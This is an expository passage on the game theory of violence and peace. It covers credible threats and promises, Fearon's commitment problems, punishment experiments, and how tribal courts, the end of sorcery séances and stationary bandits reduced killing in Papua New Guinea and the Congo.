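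Here too, second players punished less often when punishing cost them more. In the basic game without messages, they punished 65 percent of grabs when it cost $1, but only 8 percent when it cost $5. Fairness may explain part of this difference, since a grabber kept $19 of the $20 when punishment cost $1 and $15 when it cost $5.

Anger also has to be hard to fake, because otherwise bluffers would imitate it and nobody would believe it. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) found that an angry face makes some threats more convincing. According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible*, 870 people played an online game about dividing a dollar. When a responder threatened to refuse anything below 70 percent, proposers offered more if the threat came with an angry face. The face made no difference to a demand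 for an equal split, which was already believable. This shows that people treat anger as a sign of resolve, but not that they can tell real anger from good acting.

Real anger may lead a man to attack someone who has done him no wrong, or to overlook how his opponent will respond. In *Anger and Strategic Behavior*, Proto and Castagnetti made some subjects angry before a game in which players had to guess how others would reason, and the angry subjects played less well. *Grammar of Anger* (2017) proposes that anger evolved for bargaining, and that an angry person threatens harm or withholds benefits to get better treatment. This explanation fits the laboratory results rather better than the rival view that anger is a blind urge to punish, because a bargainer has reason to stop when he stands to lose more than he could gain.

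### Promises and the fear of cheating

Even a believable threat works only if it comes with a believable promise not to carry it out when the other person complies. If Ben expects Adam to attack him whether or not he steals, Adam's threat gives him no reason not to steal. Schelling pointed out that promises can be just as hard to believe as threats. A kidnapper may wish to free his prisoner, and the prisoner may be willing to promise silence in return, but once free, the prisoner has good reason to go to the police. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper material for blackmail. He argued that a company similarly benefits from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would dare to lend it money otherwise.

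People do keep some promises that nobody enforces. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith 2019) describes an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson in which subjects tended to keep their promises but not to carry out their threats. When the time came to carry out a threat, subjects did so in only one of five cases, though five cases are too few to prove much. *Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith 2025) reports a companion experiment whose results are consistent with the idea that promises encourage cooperation and that people will pay to punish someone who breaks one.

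When two enemies want to disarm, they risk more than money, so a promise alone may not be enough. Schelling advises them to proceed in small steps. If Adam and Ben each own ten knives, they can hand over one a week, and a man who is cheated loses only one week's advantage. But each has a reason to cheat in the last week, when there are no later exchanges to lose. Since both can foresee this, they also have a reason to cheat the week before, and so on back to the first week. The same problem arises in any series of meetings with a known end. People may well start disarming anyway, as they often start cooperating in experiments. But the last step is much more dangerous than the others, because one hidden knife is enough to kill an unarmed man.

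### Fearon's account of commitment problems

The political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides ever fight when both could avoid the losses by agreeing on a settlement. Suppose Adam and Ben each have an even chance of winning a fight for a meadow worth 100, and each man loses 15 by fighting, whether or not he wins. A fight is then worth 35 to each of them on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each man more than 35. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) considers two main reasons they might still fight. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength and determination, or the two may be unable to trust each other to keep to the deal.

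He illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, and repeated interaction doesn't help if the first shot kills.

A large advantage from surprise can rule out every division of the meadow. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 80 percent of the time. After subtracting the cost of fighting, a surprise attack is worth 80 − 15 = 65, so each man needs at least 65 to accept peace. Together they need 130, but the meadow is worth only 100. In general, no division is stable if surprise changes a man's expected winnings by more than the two men's combined costs of fighting. Here it changes them by 60, from 20 to 80, while the costs add up to 30.

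The other danger is that one side will grow stronger and reopen the quarrel. Suppose the meadow yields 10 a year and both men value each year's yield at nine tenths of the previous year's, so that all the yields together are again worth 100. Ben would have an 80 percent chance of winning a fight this year, but next year Adam's sons will be grown and Adam would have the 80 percent chance.

Fighting now is worth 65 to Ben and 5 to Adam. If Ben kept four fifths of the meadow for good, he would have 80 and Adam 20, so both would be better off. But Adam cannot bind himself to that division. Next year a fight will be worth only 5 to Ben, so Adam will be able to push him down to a twentieth of the meadow. Even if Adam lets him have all of this year's hay, Ben can expect only 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 from peace, so he attacks at once, even if he is sure that Adam will never attack him. Fearon writes of states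 that the weakening side fears the peace it will later have to accept. Adam might prevent the attack by making himself weaker, for example by sending two of his sons away to sea.

A concession can itself shift the balance of strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A man whose enemy demands his only gun has the same worry. Powell (2006) argues that all these commitment problems come from the same basic mechanism.

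### From states to individuals

Fearon wrote about states, but the part of his theory about surprise may fit individuals better, because a man can kill another who is asleep, while a state can seldom destroy another in one blow. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, and points out that European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

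The balance of strength also shifts between individuals. Sons grow up, wounds heal and a lone man finds allies, so the winner of a fight may wonder whether to let the loser recover. But individuals, unlike states, can often move away, and most can take a dispute over land to court. The theory should therefore apply best where people have no courts or can't use them, as with partners in an illegal trade.

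Fearon's explanation applies poorly to a tavern brawl between drunken men who aren't thinking about next year, and he grants that irrational causes matter. He sets aside the assurance game because, he argues, two sides that both prefer peace could easily agree to it by talking. This overlooks strangers, who may not know whether the other man prefers peace. Fearon also acknowledges that the lack of an enforcer is constant, so it cannot explain why one quarrel ends in bloodshed and another does not. To explain that, one must know how much a surprise attack would help or how fast the balance of strength is changing.

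### Hostages, marriages and sworn truces

Enemies with no authority to enforce their promises have tried to make them believable by putting something valuable at risk. Schelling notes that they once exchanged hostages. If Adam's son lives in Ben's house, Adam may lose his son if he attacks Ben. But once Adam has attacked, Ben gains nothing by harming the boy and gives Adam another reason for revenge. Adam can reason backward from this and doubt the threat to his son too, unless Ben is angry enough to carry it out or has a reputation to protect. Ben could also use the boy to extort concessions from a peaceful Adam. Exchanging hostages limits this abuse because each father then holds the other's child.

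Marriage between hostile families can be a gentler form of commitment. The bride may serve partly as a hostage, but grandchildren also give both families a stake in each other's welfare. In the Pacifist's Dilemma, even slight concern for a neighbour removes the temptation to attack him while he is peaceful. However, the families may still fear being attacked after the wedding, and a bad marriage gives them a new reason to fight.

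Medieval German towns faced a version of the kidnapper's problem whenever they released a prisoner who might come back for revenge. They required him to swear an *Urfehde*, which Schwerhoff and colleagues describe as a formal declaration forgoing revenge against the town or other parties involved. Towns such as Nuremberg and Stralsund recorded these oaths in the same books as the names of outlaws and banished offenders, which made it hard to deny having sworn. A man might keep the oath because he feared God or the shame of perjury, but otherwise it could restrain him only if the town could catch and punish him for breaking it.

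### Bonds to keep the peace

In England, a person who feared violence from a neighbour could ask a justice of the peace to bind him over. The neighbour then acknowledged a debt to the Crown that he would have to pay only if he broke the peace. Friends or relatives often pledged their own money as sureties.

With Pinker's payoffs of 10 for victory and 5 for peace, a man who has given a bond of *B* gets 10 − *B* by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Peace is better for him only if *B* is more than 5. This assumes that the Crown always collects the bond. If it collects from only half of those who break the peace, the bond must exceed 10.

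A bond just above 5 also does little to restrain a frightened man. As with a small flat penalty in the Pacifist's Dilemma, he must still be almost certain that his neighbour will keep the peace before he will keep it himself. This is a reason to bind both men, because each then knows that the other would also forfeit a bond by breaking the peace.

Sureties help when the man making the pledge is poor. If he owns goods worth 3, he cannot lose 5, however much he pledges. If two friends have pledged the rest, they have good reason to keep him out of trouble, and he may not want to ruin them.

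It also matters who receives the money. If the bond went to Ben, he could profit by provoking Adam or by lying about an attack. The Crown gains by collecting the bond, so unlike the holder of a hostage, it needs no anger to carry out its threat. But it must learn of the attack and have officers who can seize a man's goods.

There is little evidence on how well any of these devices worked. The German town books record that men swore truces, but not whether they kept them. The number of forfeited bonds would also be an ambiguous measure, since a low number could mean either that the bonds restrained violent men or that nobody tried to collect them. A fairer test would compare how many assaults followed similar quarrels under magistrates who readily demanded bonds and under those who seldom did.

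## Peace without a state

An English magistrate could make a violent man pledge a bond because the Crown had officers to collect it. Where no such officers exist, other people have to punish attackers, and each would rather leave it to his neighbours.

### Who will punish?

Suppose Adam has robbed one of the twenty households in his valley. If somebody beats him and takes back the goods, he will stop stealing, which is worth 2 to each household, or 40 in total. A man who confronts Adam by himself runs a risk of injury equivalent to a loss of 6. The valley would gain 34 on balance, but the man who acted would lose 4. Everyone therefore waits for someone else to act, and Adam goes unpunished.

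If all twenty households went together and shared the risk, each would lose only 0.3. But a man who stayed at home would avoid that loss, and the other nineteen would still punish Adam. In economics, a free rider is someone who enjoys a common benefit without contributing to it. A neighbour who never steals but leaves punishment to others is free riding on their efforts, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. The households could fine anyone who stayed at home, but somebody would have to collect the fine, so the same problem would arise on a smaller scale.

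### Punishment in the laboratory

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, by the economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), tested whether people will pay to punish others when they gain nothing by it. Each of four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, for a total of 1.6. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A player who kept all his tokens while the other three contributed all of theirs earned 44.

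The 112 subjects played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them penalty points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's income for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten cost 30. Three points would reduce a free rider's income from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than the 32 he could have earned by contributing. The other three players could impose this penalty together by assigning one point each, at a cost of 1 token apiece.

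Selfish players would not pay even that. In the last round, punishment comes too late to change anyone's behaviour, so nobody would punish and nobody would contribute. The same then holds for each earlier round, back to the first. Fehr and Gächter also reshuffled most of the groups after every round, so a punisher could hardly expect to benefit if his target behaved better later.

The players punished anyway. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of them contributed nothing in the last round. With it, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the tokens, and in groups that kept the same four members throughout, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything in the last round. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders, and anger can also make a lone man's threat believable. The second-order problem is therefore less severe than it would be among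 purely selfish people, at least when punishers give up little and face little danger.

Punishment is not always aimed at free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. A penalty point now cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and groups stayed together for ten rounds. In every city, students punished players who contributed less than they did. In Boston, they spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each player who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. But in some cities, students punished players who had contributed as much as they had, or more, just as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens.

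Without punishment, average contributions ranged from about 25 percent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 58 percent in the most cooperative one. With punishment, they ranged from 29 to 90 percent. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, and free riders there responded less when others punished them. In some cities, the chance to punish did not increase cooperation.

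Revenge is a likely motive. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely punishers. The increase was clear in seven of the sixteen cities.

This weakens the case for private justice. The students risked a few tokens and punished anonymously, whereas a thief in a village usually knows who beat him and where that man lives. If he and his brothers see the beating as an attack, even a justified punishment can start a feud. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation, so private punishment may work worst where people need it most. It is hard to know why from only sixteen groups of students. People may learn to accept punishment where courts are good, or good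 courts may be easier to build where people already accept punishment. The economist Herbert Gintis linked the pattern to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China does not fit, since the students in Chengdu seldom punished cooperators.

### When one man's raid endangers everyone

People are even more tempted to leave a wrongdoer unpunished if his victims are outsiders. A man who steals from another clan does his neighbours no immediate harm, and some of them may admire him for it. In *The evolution of peace*, the anthropologist Glowacki (2024) argues that this is why small societies without rulers find it so hard to achieve peace with each other.

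In such societies, a few young men can usually start a raid without anyone's permission. They ambush one or two people and are seldom hurt. They may come home with cattle or captives, and almost everywhere warriors gain status. The victims' relatives often don't know who the raiders were, so they take revenge on any member of the raiders' group. The whole group also loses trade and the use of grazing or hunting land near the border, where it has become too dangerous to go.

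Revenge against a whole clan deters each member less when the clan is larger. Suppose a raid is worth 10 to a young man in a clan of 100. In revenge, the enemy kills one clan member at random, a loss of 100, and the clan loses another 50 in trade and pasture. The raider's expected share of the 150 is only 1.5, so he still gains 8.5. In a clan of ten, his expected share would be 15, more than the raid is worth to him.

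Peace requires everyone's restraint, because a single raid can start a war. If each of a hundred men has a 1 percent chance of raiding in a given year, the chance of at least one raid is 63 percent. Glowacki describes the situation as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though he grants that chicken or the stag hunt may fit some conflicts better. In his view, lasting peace requires norms against attacking outsiders, ways of punishing those who break them, and accepted ways of settling the quarrel after an attack. He thinks groups cooperated at least occasionally by 300,000 years ago, but the social structures needed for peace appeared only within about the last 100,000 years.

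Thirty commentaries accompanied the article. In one, *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, Imada and Mifune object that Glowacki's game leaves out the option of doing nothing. The criticism is fair, since the table has only two choices, and it fits the earlier finding that Japanese students were no quicker to attack another group than their own. But war can be frequent even when most people are neutral, as the 63 percent figure shows.

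Many other commentators thought that peace was older than Glowacki allows, or that other species share some of its features. *The roots of peace* (2024) points out that animals gather peacefully where food is not worth defending, and traces the human capacity for peace partly to exchange within groups. *The intertwined nature of peace and war* (Majolo, 2024) argues that peace and war probably evolved together, which is close to Glowacki's own view. In his reply, *The challenge of peace* (2024), Glowacki kept his later date for the origin of peace. Much of this disagreement depends on how peace is defined. Bonobos from different groups sometimes groom one another and share food, but at one reserve a third of their encounters included physical aggression. Glowacki calls such relations tolerance, and uses "peace" only for relations in which people expect to settle conflicts without violence.

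A harder problem for his argument is that much of a raider's gain, including his status, comes from his own group. If a raid harms everyone else in the group, it is odd that they reward it. Some of them evidently profit, as among East African herders, where elders often receive a share of the stolen cattle. Others may want proven fighters in case the enemy attacks first. Because the group rewards raiders, it can also make raiding less attractive by withdrawing its admiration and support, without beating or fining anyone.

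### Fear of a spiral and policing by the offender's group

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin, in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), modelled two ways groups can stay at peace when their members cannot keep track of individual outsiders. In a spiral equilibrium, people respond to an attack by one outsider as if the whole group had attacked. They stay peaceful because they fear that a small dispute will spread. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish him.

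Either arrangement can deter deliberate attacks, but they work very differently after a mistake. Pinker's payoffs (5 for peace, 10 for victory, −100 for defeat and −50 for war) can illustrate this with two clans of a hundred men, where each man meets someone from the other clan once a week. Under the spiral rule, any attack leads to ten weeks of war between the clans. An attacker gains 5 once and then loses 55 a week during the war, so nobody attacks on purpose. But if each man attacks in one meeting out of 10,000 because he is drunk or has misunderstood something, the two hundred men produce an attack about once in fifty weeks, and ten weeks of war follow. Each man's average payoff is then about −4 a week.

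Under in-group policing, men make the same mistakes, but only the offender is punished. Everyone else goes on trading and visiting, and the average payoff is 4.99. The difference grows with clan size. With a thousand men in each clan, somebody attacks by mistake every five or six weeks, and the spiral rule keeps the clans at war almost two thirds of the time. Policing still yields 4.99. Mistakes cause similar trouble between two men who play tit for tat, but under the spiral rule one man's mistake also brings people who had no part in it into the conflict.

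Policing requires more knowledge than the spiral does, because the offender's clan must find out who did it. His relatives are well placed to notice who was out that night or who suddenly owns more cattle. They must also be willing to act against him, so the second-order problem reappears inside the clan. It is easier to solve there, because people who meet every day can punish a man by refusing to help him. Fear that the other clan may lose patience and start a spiral can also give them a reason to police their own members.

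Wilson (2015) extended the model to any number of groups of any size. Neither version can predict which equilibrium a particular place will reach, because the same payoffs can support either equilibrium.

Field studies describe both successes and failures of in-group policing. In one case Glowacki cites, about 150 young Daasanach men in south-western Ethiopia were planning a war. Daasanach men belong to age-sets, groups of men of about the same age. When the other sets learned of the plan, they beat the youngest men with sticks until the men gave it up. Glowacki suggests that age-sets ease the second-order problem because one member's misdeed damages the whole set's reputation. Some groups go much further to convince an enemy that they mean to keep the peace. An elder of the nearby Erbore recalled that the group had handed over two of its own people to be killed.

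At the end of August 2011, elders of the Daasanach and the neighbouring Hamar met, slaughtered sheep and promised to punish any youths who broke the peace. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead at a watering place the two peoples shared, then fled into the forest. A week later five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach man who was tending cattle. In the model's terms, policing had given way to the spiral before the elders had shown they could keep their promise.

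Such failures are common. Grueter (2026), in *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, cites research on the Turkana of Kenya, whose negotiated periods of peace are usually short. He also finds the evidence on marriage between groups inconclusive, since some societies that intermarry seem more peaceful but others fight the groups they marry into.

### Guns and pigs among the Enga

The Enga of highland Papua New Guinea have both fought open wars and settled conflicts through compensation, and researchers have counted the deaths. The Enga number between 400,000 and 500,000 and are divided into about 110 tribes. The fighting units are clans of 350 to 1,000 members. Their conflicts are small wars, though they often begin with a brawl, a rape or a stolen pig.

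From about 1850, Enga clans paid compensation in pigs after a war, which allowed trade to resume. Australian officials imposed peace in the 1950s, and fighting revived shortly before independence in 1975. For the next fifteen years men fought mainly with bows and arrows. They could have obtained guns, but according to LiveScience's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare*, they did not want to wipe one another out.

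In 1990 some young men began using shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, and their enemies did the same. They hired skilled gunmen, known as "Rambos", and replaced open battles with ambushes and raids. When one elder tried to settle a conflict in the old way, armed youths told him his day was over. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate, collected data on 501 of the wars. *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (University of Utah, 2012) gives their total as 4,816 deaths between 1991 and 2010. That is roughly 50 to 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year, higher than most estimates of homicide in medieval Europe.

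| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

The share of wars that ended after one to five deaths rose from 23 percent in 1991–1995 to 74 percent in 2006–2010. By 2010 and 2011, clans were fighting few wars. In *Toward peace*, Wiessner and Pupu (2012) credit elders who adapted customary institutions, mainly the village courts, at the public's request. The state had authorised these courts in 1974, and local leaders served as magistrates. A branch founded in 1982 dealt with wars between clans.

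The magistrates concentrated on compensation, usually in pigs. At one payment for a death, people slaughtered about a hundred pigs. Compensation changed the payoffs for both clans. The victim's clan could now get something valuable without fighting. A large public payment also showed that the offender's clan took the victim's clan seriously, so accepting the pigs did not look weak. The offender's relatives helped to pay, which gave them a reason to restrain anyone else who seemed likely to attack someone.

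The fighters' payoffs changed as well. They had depended on other people's money and approval, and around 2005 the public grew tired of the bloodshed and withdrew both. Clans' beliefs also changed, because magistrates now had mobile phones and better vehicles and could arrive before one killing led to many more. A clan that expects a quick settlement has less reason to strike first. Wiessner adds that Christianity gave people a way to talk about peace once they wanted it.

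The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, while deaths per war fell. The courts therefore seem to have worked at first more by keeping violence from spreading than by deterring the first attack, as Fearon and Laitin's model would predict. But the courts cannot explain the whole decline, because they had existed throughout the worst years and deaths per war had already dropped by almost half before 2006. Exhaustion probably came first and made people willing to use the courts.

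The Enga were not entirely without a state, since a national law gave the village courts their authority. But the state's own district courts achieved little. Only a tenth of the cases there led to a fine or jail, and the University of Utah reports that the rest collapsed or moved to the intertribal court. In that court, 98 percent of cases ended with a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. This figure may overstate the court's success, because an agreement to negotiate does not always lead to a settlement.

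Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that war could return. They cited a growing number of discontented young men and conflict over natural resources, and thought people in larger clans might refuse to pay for kinsmen they hardly knew. In February 2024, gunmen killed dozens of men in an ambush in Enga's Wapenamanda district, during a fight between the Sikin and Ambulin and their allies. Early counts of the dead ranged from 26 to 64, and even the lowest is five times the average death toll for an entire war in 2006–2010.

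One massacre shows that the peace of 2011 was fragile, though not how deadly the average Enga war has become. High-powered rifles were still available, so an ambush could succeed. The peace had depended on each clan expecting the other to go to court and on young men needing public support, and either condition can disappear much faster than the courts themselves.

### How killing stopped among the Gebusi

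Among the Gebusi, a much smaller people in the lowland rainforest of Papua New Guinea, the decline has lasted longer. Knauft and Malbrancke (2017), in *Homicide Reduction and Conflict Management In the Nomad Sub-District, Papua New Guinea*, report that killings once accounted for at least 32.9 percent of adult deaths and perhaps 40 percent before colonial rule. Killing declined in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and the last case they found was in 1989. They checked all 68 deaths since 1980 in one community and among its descendants. Even if only half of these were adult deaths after 1989, about eleven of them would have been killings at the earlier rate, but none were.

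Most Gebusi killings had been punishments for sorcery, an imaginary crime. When someone died of an illness, a spirit medium held a public séance to identify the sorcerer, and the community then killed the person the medium named. In this respect the Gebusi had solved the second-order problem, since they could unite to punish, but the people they punished were innocent.

They still believe in sorcery, and many still approve of violence against sorcerers, but they no longer hold public séances. Instead, a grieving relative pays a seer, who looks for the culprit in a dream and tells only that relative. The accusation may be the same as before, but people no longer all hear it at the same moment. As with an insult that nobody else overhears, each person may be unsure what the others know and whether they would support an attack.

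Better health and nutrition have also reduced deaths among people in their teens, twenties and thirties, the deaths most likely to lead to accusations of sorcery. Money has made other grievances easier to settle. Gebusi men often exchange sisters in marriage. In the past, if a family gave a bride and received none in return, a later death from illness often led to violent accusations between the in-laws. Now the groom's family can promise a payment instead and spread it over many years. Knauft and Malbrancke found that open disputes had increased in some ways even as killing stopped, probably because people now voiced demands they had once kept to themselves.

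Elected councillors mediate these disputes, but they cannot enforce a decision. They wait until both sides are calm enough to talk, let each speak without interruption and continue until everyone accepts a result. The most serious recent accusation never reached mediation. After a councillor's wife died in November 2016, people blamed a senior man who owned the village longhouse. He moved to another settlement with his family, and nobody attacked him.

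Some Gebusi credit Christianity. One councillor said that "if there is Church but no police, there won't be any killing". Knauft and Malbrancke think this is largely an explanation after the fact, since active churchgoers still accuse people of sorcery and one pastor believed his faith justified killing sorcerers.

Police cannot explain why the peace has lasted. By 2016 and 2017 they had left the area, the government station had effectively closed, and people said the government had "died". The neighbouring Bedamini had no effective police either, yet in May 2016 men from five of their settlements gathered for the public execution of a suspected sorcerer. His son had to pay the killers about $200 to stop hunting him. One killing is weak evidence for a comparison, but it supports Knauft and Malbrancke's view that the Gebusi's inability to unite behind an accusation matters more than fear of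 the law.

The state's role in the original decline is less certain. The Gebusi did not stop killing one another as soon as colonial officials arrived. But Glowacki lists them among the peoples whose violence fell after contact with a state, and quotes Knauft's remark that they saw colonial agents as "powerful benefactors if not saviors". Outside authority may have helped end the practice of killing, and the lack of agreement about whom to kill may have kept it from returning after the officials left.

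## The state as enforcer

The Gebusi kept the peace after the police and officials had left, but Hobbes thought no people could count on doing so without a state. His remedy was the Leviathan, a state strong enough to keep its subjects from attacking one another. Pinker writes in *The Pacifist's Dilemma* that such a state may reduce violence more consistently than anything else his book discusses.

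### The Leviathan argument

The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. A state can punish attackers heavily enough to cancel what they gain.
2. It punishes whoever attacked, without taking sides, and leaves peaceful people alone.
3. The people it punishes do not take revenge on it.
4. Attacking a neighbour therefore stops paying, and everyone can see that it has.
5. People then have less reason to strike first out of fear, or to fight for a reputation.

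If the argument is sound, a single institution, the state, acts on all three of Hobbes's causes of quarrel. A penalty removes the gain from attacking, as shown earlier with the payoffs in the Pacifist's Dilemma.

The state can also remove fear, and a small penalty may be enough. In the numerical example of Baliga and Sjöström's model, a tenth of men would attack in any case, and fear of them led everyone else to attack too. If a court adds 2.1 to every attacker's losses, nobody attacks for gain, because attacking a peaceful man brings 1 and even the boldest attacker loses 2.1. If everyone still expects war, the most reluctant man loses 12.1 by attacking and 12 by waiting to be attacked, so he waits. This makes the next most reluctant man slightly safer, so he waits too, and so on until nobody attacks. The penalty that achieves this is only about a sixth of the harm that people feared. The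 result depends on everyone knowing about the penalty and on how reluctance varies in the population.

Courts can also make honour less valuable. In the earlier example, Adam fought over a tavern seat because backing down would have exposed him to later thefts worth 18, while he lost about 5 by fighting. If a court recovers stolen property in three cases out of four, backing down exposes him to a loss of only 4.5, so he can let the seat go.

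Pinker argues that a judge has no stake in the quarrel, so self-serving bias does not inflate his penalties as it might inflate a victim's, even though victims could in principle punish attackers as heavily as the state does. If Adam and Ben disagree about who started their quarrel, a single verdict can end it, provided both accept the verdict. Pinker adds that self-control can become a habit, so people restrain themselves even when no officer is watching.

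A biased court can be worse than no court for the person it is biased against. Suppose the judge is Ben's cousin and imposes a penalty of 60 on Adam's attacks but ignores Ben's. With Pinker's payoffs, Adam now does best to keep the peace whatever Ben does. Ben attacks and gets 10, while Adam gets −100 because fighting back would leave him with −110. Without the court, both would have fought and Adam would have had −50.

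The premise about revenge is plausible where the state is much stronger than any family. A man who kills a constable gains little, because another constable will come with more men. But weak governments could not rely on this, so medieval German towns required the prisoners they released to swear not to take revenge.

### Why a ruler would protect his subjects

A ruler strong enough to stop his subjects from robbing one another is also strong enough to rob them. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why he might protect them anyway. Olson drew on the case of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people under Feng apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he taxed them every year and the bandits soon moved on. Olson called a robber who settles in one territory and taxes it a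 stationary bandit, and one who plunders and leaves a roving bandit.

Suppose a village produces 90 units a year when its families are feuding and 150 when they are at peace. A stationary bandit who takes a third collects 30 units during the feud and 50 in peacetime. If guards who can stop the feud cost him 12 units a year, he gains 8 by hiring them. A roving bandit will be gone before the extra income appears, so he has no reason to pay for guards. Olson adds that a stationary bandit will forbid his subjects to kill or maim one another, because each of them is a source of taxes.

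The ruler will not always pay for peace. If the guards cost 25, he leaves the families to fight, because peace would add 60 to the village's income but only 20 to his own. In general, a ruler who takes a third of all income spends money on order only as long as each extra coin he spends adds at least three coins to that income. He also has little financial reason to protect people who pay him nothing.

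The ruler's choice between taxing and plundering also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose he could seize all the village's animals, seed and tools, worth 300 to him, after which it would produce nothing. He makes 38 a year by taxing the village and paying the cheaper guards, so seizing everything is more profitable unless he expects to stay for at least about eight years. Olson concludes that a ruler with no reason to care about the future behaves like a roving bandit, and that subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king."

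Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested part of this theory in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas. He compiled yearly records on armed groups in 650 places from 1995 onwards. In 2000, the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram after Sony announced a new games console. Armed groups responded by settling at coltan mines, where they protected the miners and taxed the output, which is bulky and hard to hide. When the gold price rose later in the decade, they settled instead in the villages where miners spent their earnings, because miners can easily hide gold. There they sold work permits, collected taxes from each adult and set up courts.

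A stationary bandit can closely resemble a state. In 2017, for example, one rebel group controlled 108 villages, took a census, punished theft and sexual offences, and set its business tax to compete with the government's rate.

These findings support Olson's account of why bandits settle, but only partly support his account of what subjects gain. Households did better under a stationary bandit from a popular militia or the Congolese army, but not under one from an outside group. The rulers' desire for tax revenue was evidently not enough to make households better off, and it also mattered whether the rulers cared about the people they taxed. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by possessions, weddings and migration, which are at best indirect evidence about killing.

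A later study, *On the Ends of the State* by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tests Olson's point about time more directly. When a military operation stopped Congolese rebels from levying taxes, the rebels began to plunder the people they had taxed. This did not happen where the government negotiated with the rebels, although negotiating damaged the government's legitimacy. An attempt to restore the state can thus increase violence if it cuts off an armed group's tax income without disarming the group.

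Olson's theory also assumes that rulers want revenue above all. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that rulers such as Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers. The objection is serious because a ruler who wants to reshape society or destroy an enemy class may give up a lot of tax revenue to do so. Olson admits that self-interest is a caricature of human motives. His theory explains why rulers often suppress feuds, but not why they refrain from killing people themselves.

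Even a ruler who protects his subjects may give them weak incentives to be peaceful. Penalties that fall on peaceful and violent people alike leave the temptation to attack unchanged, and taxes can increase it. If a ruler takes a third of the 5 points that peace brings but cannot find and tax plunder, peace is worth 3.3 points while victory is still worth 10. The temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour rises from 5 points to 6.7, so a larger penalty is needed to deter an attack.

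### Paying for punishment in advance

People might also create an enforcer themselves, if they can overcome the second-order free-rider problem. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models a fund that people pay into before anyone has misbehaved, as they might pay for a constable. It compares this "pool punishment" with "peer punishment", in which individuals fine wrongdoers themselves.

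In their main example, groups of five can take part in a joint project. Each person may contribute 1, which the project triples and divides among the other four. If everyone contributes, each has a net gain of 2. A person may also pay 0.7 into the punishment fund, and each payment adds 0.7 to the fine on every free rider. If four people pay for both the project and the fund, the fifth person's payoff depends on what he does and whom the fund punishes.

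| The fifth person's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Pays for both | 1.3 |
| Pays for neither | 0.2 |
| Pays for the project only, and the fund ignores this | 2.0 |
| Pays for the project only, and the fund fines him | −0.8 |

A fund that punishes people who fail to support the project can last only if it also fines those who do not pay into the fund. Otherwise people do better by no longer paying, and the fund soon runs out of money. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) reports the same condition for structured populations, in which people interact only with certain others.

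People who leave punishment to others are harder to fine when individuals do the punishing than when everyone is expected to pay into a punishment fund. As long as everyone contributes to the project, nobody needs punishing, so those who would refuse to punish look the same as those who would do it. These shirkers can become common by chance, and free riders then go unpunished. With a fund, shirkers can be identified at once because they haven't paid.

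Sigmund and colleagues simulated people who copied whoever earned more. When the fund fined people who did not pay into it, pool punishers displaced peer punishers and remained dominant. Without those fines, peer punishers did better, though cooperation kept breaking down. Members of the stable fund earn 1.3 each, compared with 2 for peer punishers who all cooperate, because they must pay for the fund even when there is nobody to punish.

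The model shows how people who only copy success could come to support a rudimentary police force. But the fund took hold only if people could stay out of the project and earn a modest income alone. When participation was compulsory, free riders took over. Violence is closer to the compulsory case, because people cannot opt out of having violent neighbours as herders can opt out of sharing a pasture. The model also omits antisocial punishment and does not address who would police the enforcers.

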